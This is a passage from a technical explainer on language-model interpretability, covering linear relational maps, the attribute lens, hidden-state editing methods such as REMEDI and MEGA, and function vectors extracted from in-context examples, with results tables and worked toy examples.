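The researchers then compiled 79 relations that overlapped by design, including several whose answer is always a country or a year. In all three models, high scores clustered in blocks of relations with a shared property. One block contained relations whose answer is a country, such as the location of a landmark or the country where people speak a language. Another contained antonyms of adjectives and nouns. A third contained relations that need little more than copying, such as the company that makes a chip or the mathematician a theorem is named after. Scores between blocks with no common property were zero.

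Some groups did not behave as expected. The gender relations split into two blocks, one for roles such as occupations and one for names of people such as actors and athletes. The relations about age, such as an animal and its young, had nothing in common. A map that only extracted gender should work for both actors and occupations. The split suggests that the model encodes gender differently in the two kinds of subject, so two maps with the same answer type aren't necessarily interchangeable.

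Christ and colleagues conclude that linear maps mostly extract coarse properties and don't encode distinct relations. That is too strong for the original 47 relations, whose table they describe as nearly diagonal. The results for the 79 relations show that maps can be interchangeable when relations overlap, but the researchers chose those relations to overlap.

### Fitting 47 maps into one small network

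Storing a separate matrix for each of the 47 relations in GPT-J takes 47 × 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, which here means a set of small arrays that multiply together to produce any of the matrices. In the simpler of their two designs, the matrix for a relation is

W = A (c₁G₁ + c₂G₂ + … + cₖGₖ) Bᵀ

B compresses the subject's state to a short vector, the small matrices G transform it, and A expands the result to full size. All relations share A, B and the G matrices. Only the coefficients c differ, and the network computes them from a vector for the relation's name or prompt. (Appending a 1 to the subject's state adds the constant term b.)

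With k = 8 and short vectors of 50 numbers, which were among the sizes the researchers tried, A and B together have 409,600 parameters, the G matrices have 20,000, and the matrix that produces the coefficients has 32,768, for a total of 462,368. Separate low-rank maps for the 47 relations would stay under a million parameters only at rank 1 or 2.

The researchers kept the language model fixed and trained the network to predict the first token of each true object. Networks with fewer than a million parameters were more accurate than both the 47 Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41, and low-rank maps trained one relation at a time. Adding a nonlinear network to process the relation vector made the results worse.

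This comparison favours the tensor network, which was trained on the whole dataset, while each Jacobian map used eight examples. It also doesn't show that the relations share properties. The 47 relations overlap little in cross-evaluation, but their maps still compress well, so the maps must share some other structure. They might, for instance, all use the same few directions of the subject's state.

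### New subjects and new relations

Christ and colleagues also held out a quarter of the subject–object pairs. Across the 79 relations, the network averaged 0.42 on the held-out pairs, compared with 0.30 for the most-common-answer baseline. The network scored higher than the baseline on 49 relations, the same on 8 and lower on 22. It scored at least as high as the baseline on 34 of the original 47 relations.

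The average of 0.42 therefore covers both relations for which the network works and relations for which a constant answer is as good or better. The lead of 0.12 is modest compared with that of the maps that Ravfogel and colleagues trained separately for each relation, though they tested different relations and only facts that the model could recall.

A harder test holds out entire relations, so the network must produce a working map from the new relation's vector alone, without any examples. On 20 relations held out from the set of 79, it beat always guessing the most common answer on 15 and the Jacobian map on 12, even though the Jacobian map was computed from examples of the relation. But it succeeded only when training had included a relation so similar that the two maps were effectively interchangeable. In those cases the network was reusing an existing map for a property rather than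 constructing one for a new relation.

For arithmetic, by contrast, the average score on held-out relations was 0.96 over three runs. The researchers used 25 additions and 25 subtractions, such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", and held out a quarter of them from training. A map that always gives the same answer can't explain this score, because each answer occurs only once per relation. Neither can a map that extracts a property of the subject, because 13 has to become 19 under "plus 6" and 10 under "minus 3". The matrix must therefore depend on the relation itself. Unlike a set that contains currencies and chief executives, arithmetic relations also form a regular series, so the map for a missing number could lie between the maps for its neighbours.

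On the arithmetic set, a network trained with random relation vectors in place of the real ones still memorized its training examples but did much worse on held-out pairs. With random subject and object vectors, small networks couldn't even memorize the training examples. The networks' success therefore depends on structure in the language model's own vectors.

### Why the Jacobian maps score 0.41 here and 0.59 elsewhere

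Hernandez and colleagues reported a mean faithfulness of 0.59 for the same 47 relations, measuring the map's agreement with GPT-J on facts that GPT-J gets right. Christ and colleagues use the same word for the map's agreement with the true object.

Suppose GPT-J correctly names the headquarters of 50 companies out of 100. The map gives the same answer for 30 of those 50 and gets none of the others right. It scores 30/50 = 0.6 if we count only the companies GPT-J got right, and 30/100 = 0.3 if we count all of them. A map that copied GPT-J perfectly would score 1.0 by the first measure and 0.5 by the second. Since GPT-J answered about half of the dataset correctly, the choice of measure can make a large difference.

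The gap may also come from the scaling factor β, which is missing from the formula that Christ and colleagues give for their Jacobian maps. Hernandez and colleagues found that their own average falls to 0.43 without β, so its absence could explain most of the gap even if the two groups had tested the same facts. Either way, the 0.41 does not reliably show how well properly scaled Jacobian maps work.

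### Maps estimated one relation at a time

Joint training might itself make the maps interchangeable, because a network with only eight small matrices for 47 relations has to reuse them. Christ and colleagues don't say clearly whether the maps in their cross-evaluation came from the shared network or were estimated separately, so it matters whether separately estimated maps are also interchangeable.

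Rohweder and colleagues provide the best evidence, from Jacobian maps that they estimated separately for OLMo 3 7B. They kept the subjects and the constant term b and replaced only the matrix W with one from another relation, rather than moving a whole map to new subjects. They paired capitals with largest cities, and athletes' positions with their sports. The table shows the number of correct answers.

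| Relation tested | Subjects | Its own matrix | Matrix from the paired relation | Matrix from "official currency" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | not tested |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | not tested |

Combining the constant term for capitals with the matrix for largest cities still gives 12 capitals. The matrix mostly supplies information about the subject, and the constant term largely determines which relation the answer belongs to. Across 500 estimates of the constant term from other reference subjects, replacing the matrix reduced the number of correct answers by one or two on average.

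The constant term does more than select a type of answer. The constant term for capitals led to capitals rather than largest cities, although both are cities and the two differ in all 22 countries, as Ankara and Istanbul do in Turkey. The matrices aren't fully interchangeable either, since using the currency matrix gave only about half as many correct cities.

These results fit the claim about properties for the matrix, but not for the whole map. They also help explain the blocks in cross-evaluation, which applies both the matrix and the constant term to another relation. When a landmark map gives the right country for a food, its constant term may make countries more likely outputs while its matrix selects the country linked to that food.

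Some errors also look like extracted properties. The full map for capitals or largest cities sometimes gave a famous city associated with the country, such as Geneva for Switzerland or Paris for Morocco. But the evidence is limited because it covers only two pairs of relations in one model, and the researchers chose β after seeing earlier results on some of the same subjects.

### Controls for a new study

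The most useful pairs of relations share subjects and answer type but have different answers. Capital and largest city qualify only for some countries. The original dataset has 18 countries in both relations, and nine of them have the same city as the answer to both, so a map that encodes only the capital relation can still score 0.5 on largest cities. Father and mother would be better because they share 748 subjects and both have a name as the answer, but Rohweder and colleagues couldn't use them because both maps had a faithfulness of only 0.07. Films are worth trying, since each has a director, a producer and a screenwriter, as long as the study leaves out films where one person did two of these jobs.

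A new study should estimate the maps separately as well as jointly and run the same cross-evaluation on both. If the blocks appear only with joint training, the shared network probably created them. Replacing W and b one at a time would then show which part encodes the relation.

Each cell also needs a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that cell's subjects, and scores against both the true answers and the model's answers. When Valer and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the language of a sentence, their Jacobian map had an F1 score of 0.48 against the model's answers but 0.01 against the true languages, because of a strong bias towards "Arabic" and "Swahili".

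The last control is to change one fact and check the others. Ravfogel and colleagues did this in small transformers they had trained on invented facts. They used a relation's map to alter a subject's vector so that the answer for that relation should change, then measured how often it changed as intended and how often the answers for the subject's other relations stayed the same. Their selectivity score is the geometric mean of the two rates, so it is high only if both are high. It was high whenever the vectors were large enough to store all the facts. The same test could be run in a pretrained model. If a map for citizenship encodes only the country linked to a person, using it to change someone's citizenship from French to Japanese should also change the model's answer about their native language.

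## Reading and editing an attribute with an estimated map

Besides predicting the model's answer, an estimated map for "plays the instrument" can show which instrument a musician's hidden state encodes in any text, even one that never mentions music. Inverting the map gives an edit to that state that should make the model name a different instrument.

### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues call the reading method the attribute lens. They compute βWh + b and apply the unembedding, as in the faithfulness test, but h can be the hidden state at the subject's last token in any text that mentions the subject. The logit lens, which uses no map, shows the likely next word instead of an attribute. The text "Bill Bradley was a" asks about neither sport nor education, but in GPT-J the maps for "plays sport" and "attended university" both gave high-probability answers at his name. (Bradley,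 a former US senator, played basketball and studied at Princeton.)

The lens can also show a fact that the model's output contradicts. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as Oslo being the capital of England, and then begin the same sentence a third time. Another 11,891 prompts state the falsehood once and tell the model to repeat it exactly. GPT-J would have answered correctly without the false statements. The researchers applied the lens to the last mention of the subject ("England") and checked where the true answer ranked.

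| Prompt | Source of the ranking | True answer first | In top two | In top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | GPT-J's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Falsehood repeated | Attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | GPT-J's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat | Attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

These rates are close to the maps' mean faithfulness of 0.59 on ordinary prompts, although the two figures may weight the relations differently. The falsehood therefore seems to change the answer at the end of the prompt while leaving most of the information at "England" intact. But the lens misses the true answer in about four in ten cases, so a disagreement between lens and output may only mean that the map is wrong. A disagreement is more informative for relations whose maps have high faithfulness on ordinary prompts.

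A reading can also be wrong because the model associates the name with someone or something else. Rohweder and colleagues estimated a similar lens from the prompt "{} is known for" and applied it to the actor Rolf Thommessen. The top token was "whistlebl", probably because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on digital whistleblowing. A map returns some word for any state, so it is worth applying it to a few subjects for which the relation makes no sense, to see what it returns when there is no attribute to read.

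### Running the map backwards

Suppose we want GPT-J to continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Cat Stevens plays the guitar, so we record his subject state s′ and output state o′ as well as s and o for Miles Davis. If the map fits both musicians, then

o = βWs + b

o′ = βWs′ + b

Subtracting the first line from the second removes b:

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

Solving for the change in the subject state gives

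Δs = s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Hernandez and colleagues found that edits of this size were too weak, so they left out the factor 1/β and used Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o). For GPT-J, this makes the edit 2.25 times as large as the derived one. They add Δs to the state at the subject's last token, after the chosen layer, and then run the remaining layers.

Inverting W directly doesn't work well. W scales different directions by different factors, called singular values, and its inverse divides by them. Some of these factors are very small, so dividing by them turns a tiny error in o′ − o into a huge change in s.

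In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of a state encodes a musician's instrument and the second encodes something else, such as birthplace. W multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.01, with b = 0 and β = 1.

| | Miles Davis | Cat Stevens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject state | (1, 4) | (−1, 2) | (−2, −2) |
| Output according to the map | (2, 0.04) | (−2, 0.02) | (−4, −0.02) |
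| Output of the real network | (2, 0.1) | (−2, −0.2) | (−4, −0.3) |

The map is nearly right, with errors of at most 0.22. But its full inverse turns the real difference (−4, −0.3) into Δs = (−2, −30), which moves Miles Davis to (−1, −26), far from any state the network normally produces. A rank-1 inverse keeps only the larger singular value and sets the rest of the change to zero, so Δs = (−2, 0) and the edited state is (−1, 4), with Cat Stevens's first coordinate and Miles Davis's second.

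Edits in GPT-J improve up to a rank of about 256 and then get worse, because the rank has to be high enough to include all the directions that matter and low enough to leave out the noisy ones. Faithfulness stays level because reading doesn't involve an inverse.

### The causality score

The causality score is the share of edits after which the first token of the new object is the model's top prediction. In GPT-J, it averages 0.81 across relations, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximize this score, so the reported scores are probably somewhat inflated. Capital cities scored between 0.92 and 0.94 depending on the wording of the prompt, and occupations between 0.55 and 0.58.

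The editing score is higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, probably because editing requires less of the map. To read an attribute, the map has to produce the right word on its own. In an edit, the researcher supplies the target o′, and the rest of the network turns the edited state into a word.

Three comparisons help interpret the 0.81. The researchers replaced s with the other subject's whole state s′, which should work as well as any edit can. They also replaced s with o′, and separately with the unembedding vector for the new word, to check whether the edit works only by writing the answer into the subject's position. Across layers, the results of the edit from the inverted map closely followed those of the full swap, but those of the other two replacements did not.

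Across relations, causality and faithfulness have a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-J, 0.85 in GPT-2 XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B. So a relation that is easy to read from the subject's state is usually easy to edit there too. GPT-J's correlation is partly due to tuning, though, because the researchers chose β to maximize the agreement. With β = 1, it is 0.58.

Edits fail at late layers, even where the map still reads the attribute correctly, probably because attention heads have already copied information about the trumpet to later tokens. Swapping in the whole hidden state for Cat Stevens fails at similar layers, so the failure comes from the kind of intervention, not the map.

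### One direction per attribute

An edit computed from o′ − o needs a particular pair of subjects. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, use the inverted map to find one reusable direction for each attribute, such as "located in France":

v = W†(o − b), averaged over training prompts whose answer is France, then scaled to length 1

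Here W† is the low-rank inverse. They also estimate the map with a different o, the average state over all the tokens of the object's name, taken from a layer before the last one (layer 21 of 32 in Llama2-7b). Averaging helps with long names. This is possible because the method doesn't need to apply the unembedding to the result.

To classify a city, they take the dot product of its state with each country's direction and pick the country with the largest result. To edit it, they subtract the old country's direction and add the new one's at every layer, which avoids the late-layer problem. The step is 7.5% of the state's length in Llama2-7b and 5% in GPT-J. The table compares this method with using directions from a support vector machine (SVM), a standard trained linear classifier, and with using the average of the states for each attribute.

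| Direction | Llama2-7b, classification | Llama2-7b, editing | GPT-J, classification | GPT-J, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inverted map, first token and final layer | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average state | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The gain in editing over the SVM is statistically significant in both models, but the gain in classification is significant only in Llama2-7b. The editing scores aren't comparable with the 0.81 above because Chanin and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than both. They also had to leave out one-to-one relations such as capitals, since each direction needs at least one subject for training and another for testing.

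Surprisingly, when they estimated the map from a single example, a city in France gave a poor direction for France (0.31 on both measures), while a city in another country gave a good one (0.69 and 0.70). They don't have an explanation, but the algebra suggests one. With one example s₀, the constant term is b = F(s₀) − Js₀. If the same example also supplies o = F(s₀), then o − b = Js₀, and inverting J gives back part of s₀. If s₀ is the state for Lyon, the "direction for France" is then part of that state, with other facts about Lyon mixed in. An example from another country adds a contrast between the two countries.

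The best layer again depends on the use. Directions from earlier layers edit better, while classification improves up to layer 19 in Llama2-7b. Chanin and colleagues also warn that a correct answer doesn't prove that the state encodes the fact. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood, and such a person's state may contain nothing about a father.

The Jacobian lens can be used to edit a state without estimating a relation. It assigns a vector to each word in the vocabulary. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thinks of a sport and then names it. The researchers measure the state's coordinates along the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby", swap the two numbers, and leave the rest of the state unchanged. The model then reports rugby. Across many categories, these swaps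 brought the new item into the top five outputs in 88% of trials. The model had picked the original items itself, so the test doesn't show how well the method would change a stored fact about a subject.

### Learned edit vectors

A researcher can also train the edit directly. The method REMEDI, from Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, starts from a phrase such as "plays the oboe". It averages the model's hidden states for the phrase into a vector a and computes

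new subject state = old subject state + Wa + b

Unlike the W of a relation map, this W translates a description of an attribute into an edit, and the same W is used for all relations. Training raises the probability of text that fits the new attribute, lowers the probability of the old answer, and penalizes changes to the predictions for the words in between.

On 5,000 held-out edits from CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts such as Megan Rapinoe playing tennis, REMEDI made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% when the new fact was stated in the prompt. However, REMEDI needed 5,000 training examples, while eight are enough for a relation map. Weight editors such as ROME instead change a feedforward matrix, so the new fact holds in every prompt. In the same test, ROME also altered about 21% of the model's predictions about similar subjects.

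REMEDI altered none of those predictions, but only because it edits one subject's state in one run. Its side effects fall on that subject. After an edit that changed Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice. The researchers measured these side effects by scoring how similar the model's descriptions of a subject were before and after an edit. The score was 24.8 for REMEDI and 40.5 for stating the fact in the prompt.

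### Side effects on the subject's other attributes

A causality score can't detect damage like this. Replacing Miles Davis's whole state with Cat Stevens's scores very well, although the swap also changes Davis's birthplace and everything else about him.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test for both. In a prompt about Paris, they try to change only the city's continent, using the state from a text about Tokyo. The model should then continue "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" and still continue "People in Paris speak" with "French".

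- Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute whose answer changes to the new value
- Isolation = share of prompts about the other attributes whose answer stays the same
- Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

Swapping the whole state scores high on Cause and very low on Isolation. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes RAVEL's city data, reports that this swap fails completely. Huang and colleagues got the best results on Llama2-7B by training a subspace for each attribute with both Cause and Isolation in the objective.

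An edit from an inverted map should change other attributes less than a full swap does, since it only moves the state along directions that the relation's matrix reads. But related relations may read the same directions. In OLMo 3 7B, the matrices for "capital" and "largest city" were largely interchangeable, so an edit that changes a country's capital should often change its largest city too. One-to-one relations have a more basic problem, since changing the attribute may change the subject itself. After an edit by Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J gave "walked" as the past tense of "close", and it is hard to see how a state could produce that answer and still represent "close".

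Recent editing methods have much the same weakness. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) steer hidden states in many layers, but only when a detector finds that the prompt concerns the edited fact. Their method, MEGA, fits a map from states for the old fact to states for the new one. On CounterFact it succeeds in 99% of edits and preserves 87–89% of unrelated facts. In a test with well-known subjects, they also asked about other relations of the edited subject.

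| Method | What it changes | GPT-2 XL: edit succeeds | GPT-2 XL: other relations preserved | LLaMA2-7B: edit succeeds | LLaMA2-7B: other relations preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA | States in many layers | 80% | 32% | 82% | 33% |
| SAKE | Final-layer state, by an affine map | 45% | 38% | 47% | 48% |
| ROME | Weights | 96% | 27% | 99% | 53% |
| In-context editing | The prompt | 96% | 39% | 93% | 86% |

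The comparison covers only 120 edits and two older models, and it doesn't include an inverted relation map. Still, MEGA scored 87–89% on unrelated facts and 32–33% on the same subject's other relations, so a high score on the first doesn't imply a high score on the second. Success rates also matter, because an edit that changes nothing has no side effects.

Part of the difficulty may come from linearity. *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues theoretically that linear updates to hidden states face a built-in trade-off between making the edit work and leaving other knowledge alone. *SUIT* (2025) reports that restricting weight edits to the features aligned with the target attribute preserved more of the model's other knowledge without making the edits less successful. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*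 (2025) points out that edits to several facts about one subject can disturb one another.

Other attributes should change with the edit. If Paris moves to Japan, its continent should become Asia, so a good test lists in advance which answers should change and which should stay fixed. Current methods do poorly on the answers that should change. MEGA got 28% and 45% on two kinds of question that require reasoning from the edited fact in GPT-2 XL, and 7% and 25% in LLaMA2-7B. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) suggests that how well edits carry over depends partly on how the model represents relations. Some language models trained on family relations learned to infer withheld "father" and "mother" facts from "son" and "daughter" facts with over 98% accuracy, while others stayed below 40%. In the successful models, each relation acted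 as a matrix between the two people's vectors, and this structure helped edits carry over to related facts.

### Whether an edit lasts over a longer text

The scores above each cover a single answer of a few words. Hernandez and colleagues also print samples of the text their edited models generate. These read fluently, and one that credits Siri to Google goes on to mention Google Maps, but they are only about a sentence long. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that control models through their hidden states, found little evidence that such control holds over long texts or several turns of conversation.

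An edit can fail because it is applied at too few tokens or too many. According to *AnyEdit* (2025), an edit at a single token loses influence as the output grows, and works poorly when the new knowledge takes more than about 100 tokens to state. Edits at every token can add up until the output becomes incoherent. *VERS* (2026) reports that an intermediate approach is workable for reasoning models. It adds a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer, to reduce expressions of doubt. The vector removed 99–100% of the detected doubt at every point up to the 50th paragraph, and repetition fell over the course of the answer.

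Doubt is a feature of style, and a fact about one subject may behave differently. When the model writes "Davis" again three sentences later, it computes a new state for the name, which may still encode the trumpet because the edit didn't change it. A long-text test should therefore compare editing only the first mention with editing every mention, and check which instrument the model names each time.

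## Extracting a function vector from worked examples and steering with it

The edits in the last section change a fact about a subject, whereas a function vector changes the relation that the model applies to the subject. Given "France → Paris, Peru → Lima, Italy →", a language model continues with "Rome", although no word in the prompt names the relation. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2023, two research groups independently extracted a vector for the relation at the last token of such prompts and used it to make models name capitals in prompts with no examples.

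### Copying the state at the last token

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the early layers compress the examples S into a vector θ, and that the later layers apply θ to the new item x:

answer = f(x, θ), where θ = A(S)

They tested this in four steps.

1. Write a prompt with example pairs and end it with an unrelated item, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
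2. Save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and replace the state at the arrow after layer L with θ.
4. Check whether the model answers "Yellow".

The unrelated item in step 1 keeps information about corn out of θ. Step 3 leaves out the examples so that the later layers can't read them directly. Since θ overwrites everything at the arrow, those layers also have to fetch "Corn" from its own position.

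Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with examples. Without examples or θ, they reached only 10–20%. GPT-J named the right capital 72% of the time with θ, compared with 80% with examples and 19% with neither. For people's native languages, θ did as well as the examples (82%), but for changing capital letters to lowercase, accuracy was 46% with θ and 100% with examples. The researchers chose L on separate data, and the best value was a similar intermediate layer in all seven models.

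Hendel and colleagues also inserted a θ that contradicts the prompt. When the prompt's examples put verbs in the past tense and θ came from examples that put them in the "-ing" form, LLaMA models gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the models performed the inserted task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers therefore rely mainly on the state at the last token, even when they can attend to the examples.

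### Finding the attention heads that carry the task

A copied hidden state also contains whatever else the model computed at that position. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) isolated the part that identifies the task. They looked only at attention heads, because these move information between tokens.

1. For each task, run the model on 100 prompts with ten correct examples each. Average every head's output at the last token to get ā.
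2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, as in "France → Lima, Peru → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Italy →", so that the examples no longer demonstrate a relation.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by ā, and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns:

   effect of a head = P("Rome" | shuffled prompt, head output set to ā) − P("Rome" | shuffled prompt)

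4. Average this effect over tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest averages.
5. The function vector for a task is the sum of the mean outputs of these heads on that task:

   v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

This method is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one component. Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 heads in Llama 2 7B, and 100 in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, even the strongest head restores only about 5 percentage points of the correct answer's probability by itself. The chosen heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples.

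Step 3 takes a lot of compute. With 18 tasks and 25 shuffled prompts per task, GPT-J needs about 200,000 patched runs. But the list of heads is the same for every task, so a new relation only requires step 1 and the sum in step 5.

To use the vector, they add it to the hidden state h at the last token, once and without any scaling factor:

new state = h + v

The function vector is added about a third of the way through the network, after layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. Adding it about two-thirds of the way through or later has almost no effect.

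Other researchers have extracted such vectors from feedforward outputs or by optimization. *Task vector* and *function vector* often mean the same thing, although some papers use *task vector* for the difference between two sets of model weights. According to *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), researchers still disagree about where to extract the vector and which activations count as a task vector.

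### How much of the task the vector restores

The main test covered six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals of countries, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so the figures are the share of those questions that it also answers correctly with the vector.

| Model | Shuffled examples | No examples |
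|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J + average hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J + function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX + function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B + function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The last column is the stricter test because shuffled examples still reveal what kind of word the answer should be, and the models get a third to a half of those questions right without the vector. On 34 further tasks with no examples, the vector recovered 46.1% accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. It also works in prompts whose format differs from the one it was extracted from.

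Results in GPT-J ranged from 83% for capitals to 20% for past tenses. The vector had little effect on synonyms, sentiment, lowercasing and athletes' sports. The weak effect on athletes' sports is surprising because the affine map for that relation matched GPT-J's answers for 76% of athletes. An attribute that is easy to decode with an affine map is therefore not always easy to elicit by adding one vector.

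### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before this work, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head. If a text contains "Miles Davis" and later "Miles" again, an induction head at the second "Miles" attends to "Davis" and predicts it will come next. This copying can continue a repeated pattern, but it can't supply an answer such as "Rome" when that word is not in the prompt.

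Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A head's induction score was the share of its attention that went to the expected token when a random sequence of 50 tokens repeated. Its function-vector score was the effect from step 3 above. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The scores are still related, since function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

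Replacing the outputs of the top induction heads with their averages lowers accuracy on prompts with ten examples, but some of those heads also have high function-vector scores, so the drop may not come from induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still lowered accuracy substantially. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to find the function-vector heads, so the result isn't just a consequence of how they chose the heads.

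The result depends on model size and on how in-context learning is defined. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally. Earlier studies measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrinks as models grow.

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads during the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later fell, and no head changed in the other direction. The researchers suggest that induction helps the more complex mechanism develop, but testing this would require preventing induction heads from forming during training.

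### Why this is not a fixed offset

When Todd and colleagues applied the unembedding to the function vector for capitals, the top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The vector for plurals gave plural nouns. The antonym vector gave words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". The English–French vector gave nonsense.

The vector could therefore work simply by making capitals more likely, like the feedforward output that Merullo and colleagues transplanted. To check this, Todd and colleagues trained a new vector to give the same probabilities as v for v's top 100 words. The new vector scored 58% on capitals, compared with 83% for v, and 5% on antonyms, compared with 48%. Matching the whole vocabulary raised the antonym score to 40% but lowered the capitals score to 29%. This last result is hard to interpret, because 50,000 word scores almost completely determine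 a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a perfect match would be nearly the same vector as v, except perhaps for its length.

Better evidence comes from the words whose probability rises most when v is added. For South Africa, these were the opening tokens of "Pretoria", "Johannesburg", "Durban", "Cape Town" and "Kimberley". For Syria, "Damascus" came first. If the layers after layer 9 were affine, adding v would change the final state by the same amount for every country:

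F(h + v) − F(h) = Wv

The later layers must combine the function vector v with the subject in a nonlinear way. Adding v raises the score of "Pretoria" more than that of "Damascus" when the subject is South Africa, and less when it is Syria. If the later layers were linear, and we ignore layer normalization, adding v would raise each word's score by the same amount for every country, so the same words would always rise the most.

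A toy example shows how this can happen. At the last token, p is 1 if the subject is France, q is 1 if it is China, and t is 1 if the task is to name a capital. Otherwise each is 0. A later feedforward layer raises the score of "Paris" by max(0, p + t − 1) and that of "Beijing" by max(0, q + t − 1). With t = 0, neither score changes. Adding the same vector in both cases, one that increases t by 1, raises "Paris" for France and "Beijing" for China. Adding it after this layer changes neither score.

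The toy example also shows that function vectors are compatible with affine relation maps. When t is fixed at 1, the two increases are p and q, which are linear in the subject. Choosing the relation takes a nonlinear step, but the map from subject to object for the chosen relation can still be affine.

In a real model, function vectors lose their effect in late layers, which fits this account. This is weaker evidence on its own, because linear later layers could also treat a vector differently depending on where it enters. The offsets that Merullo and colleagues studied show the opposite pattern, working best in late layers and hardly at all in early ones. Function vectors also differ in that a single one can trigger antonyms in both directions, which no fixed offset can do.

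### Adding and subtracting function vectors

Word vectors for related pairs can form parallelograms, and Todd and colleagues asked whether function vectors can too. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. They combined the three vectors to get a fourth task, naming the capital of the last item:

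v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

The table compares this sum with ten worked examples of the fourth task and with a function vector extracted from such examples. This test includes questions that the model gets wrong.

| Task, applied to the last item | Model | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Sum of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | GPT-J | 32% | 15% | 60% |
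| Name the capital | Llama 2 13B | 86% | 73% | 37% |
| Name the capital | Llama 2 70B | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalize | GPT-J | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Capitalize | Llama 2 70B | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Translate into French | GPT-J | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Translate into French | Llama 2 70B | 84% | 13% | 17% |

The sum sometimes beats both alternatives, but its success with capitals in GPT-J doesn't carry over to Llama 2 13B. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when one vector triggers a mechanism that selects a word and another triggers a separate mechanism that transforms it. Composition fails for French translation in every model they tried, and even the extracted vector does poorly on that task.

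### Function vectors for relations in images

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to two models that read both images and text, OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL. Each example consisted of an image and the names of two objects, with the second object, say, above the first. In the corrupted prompts, the four examples showed four different relations. Fu and colleagues again added up the outputs of the top ten heads. On their synthetic images, the resulting vectors worked best at around layer 19, and accuracy peaked with 6 to 12 heads and fell with more.

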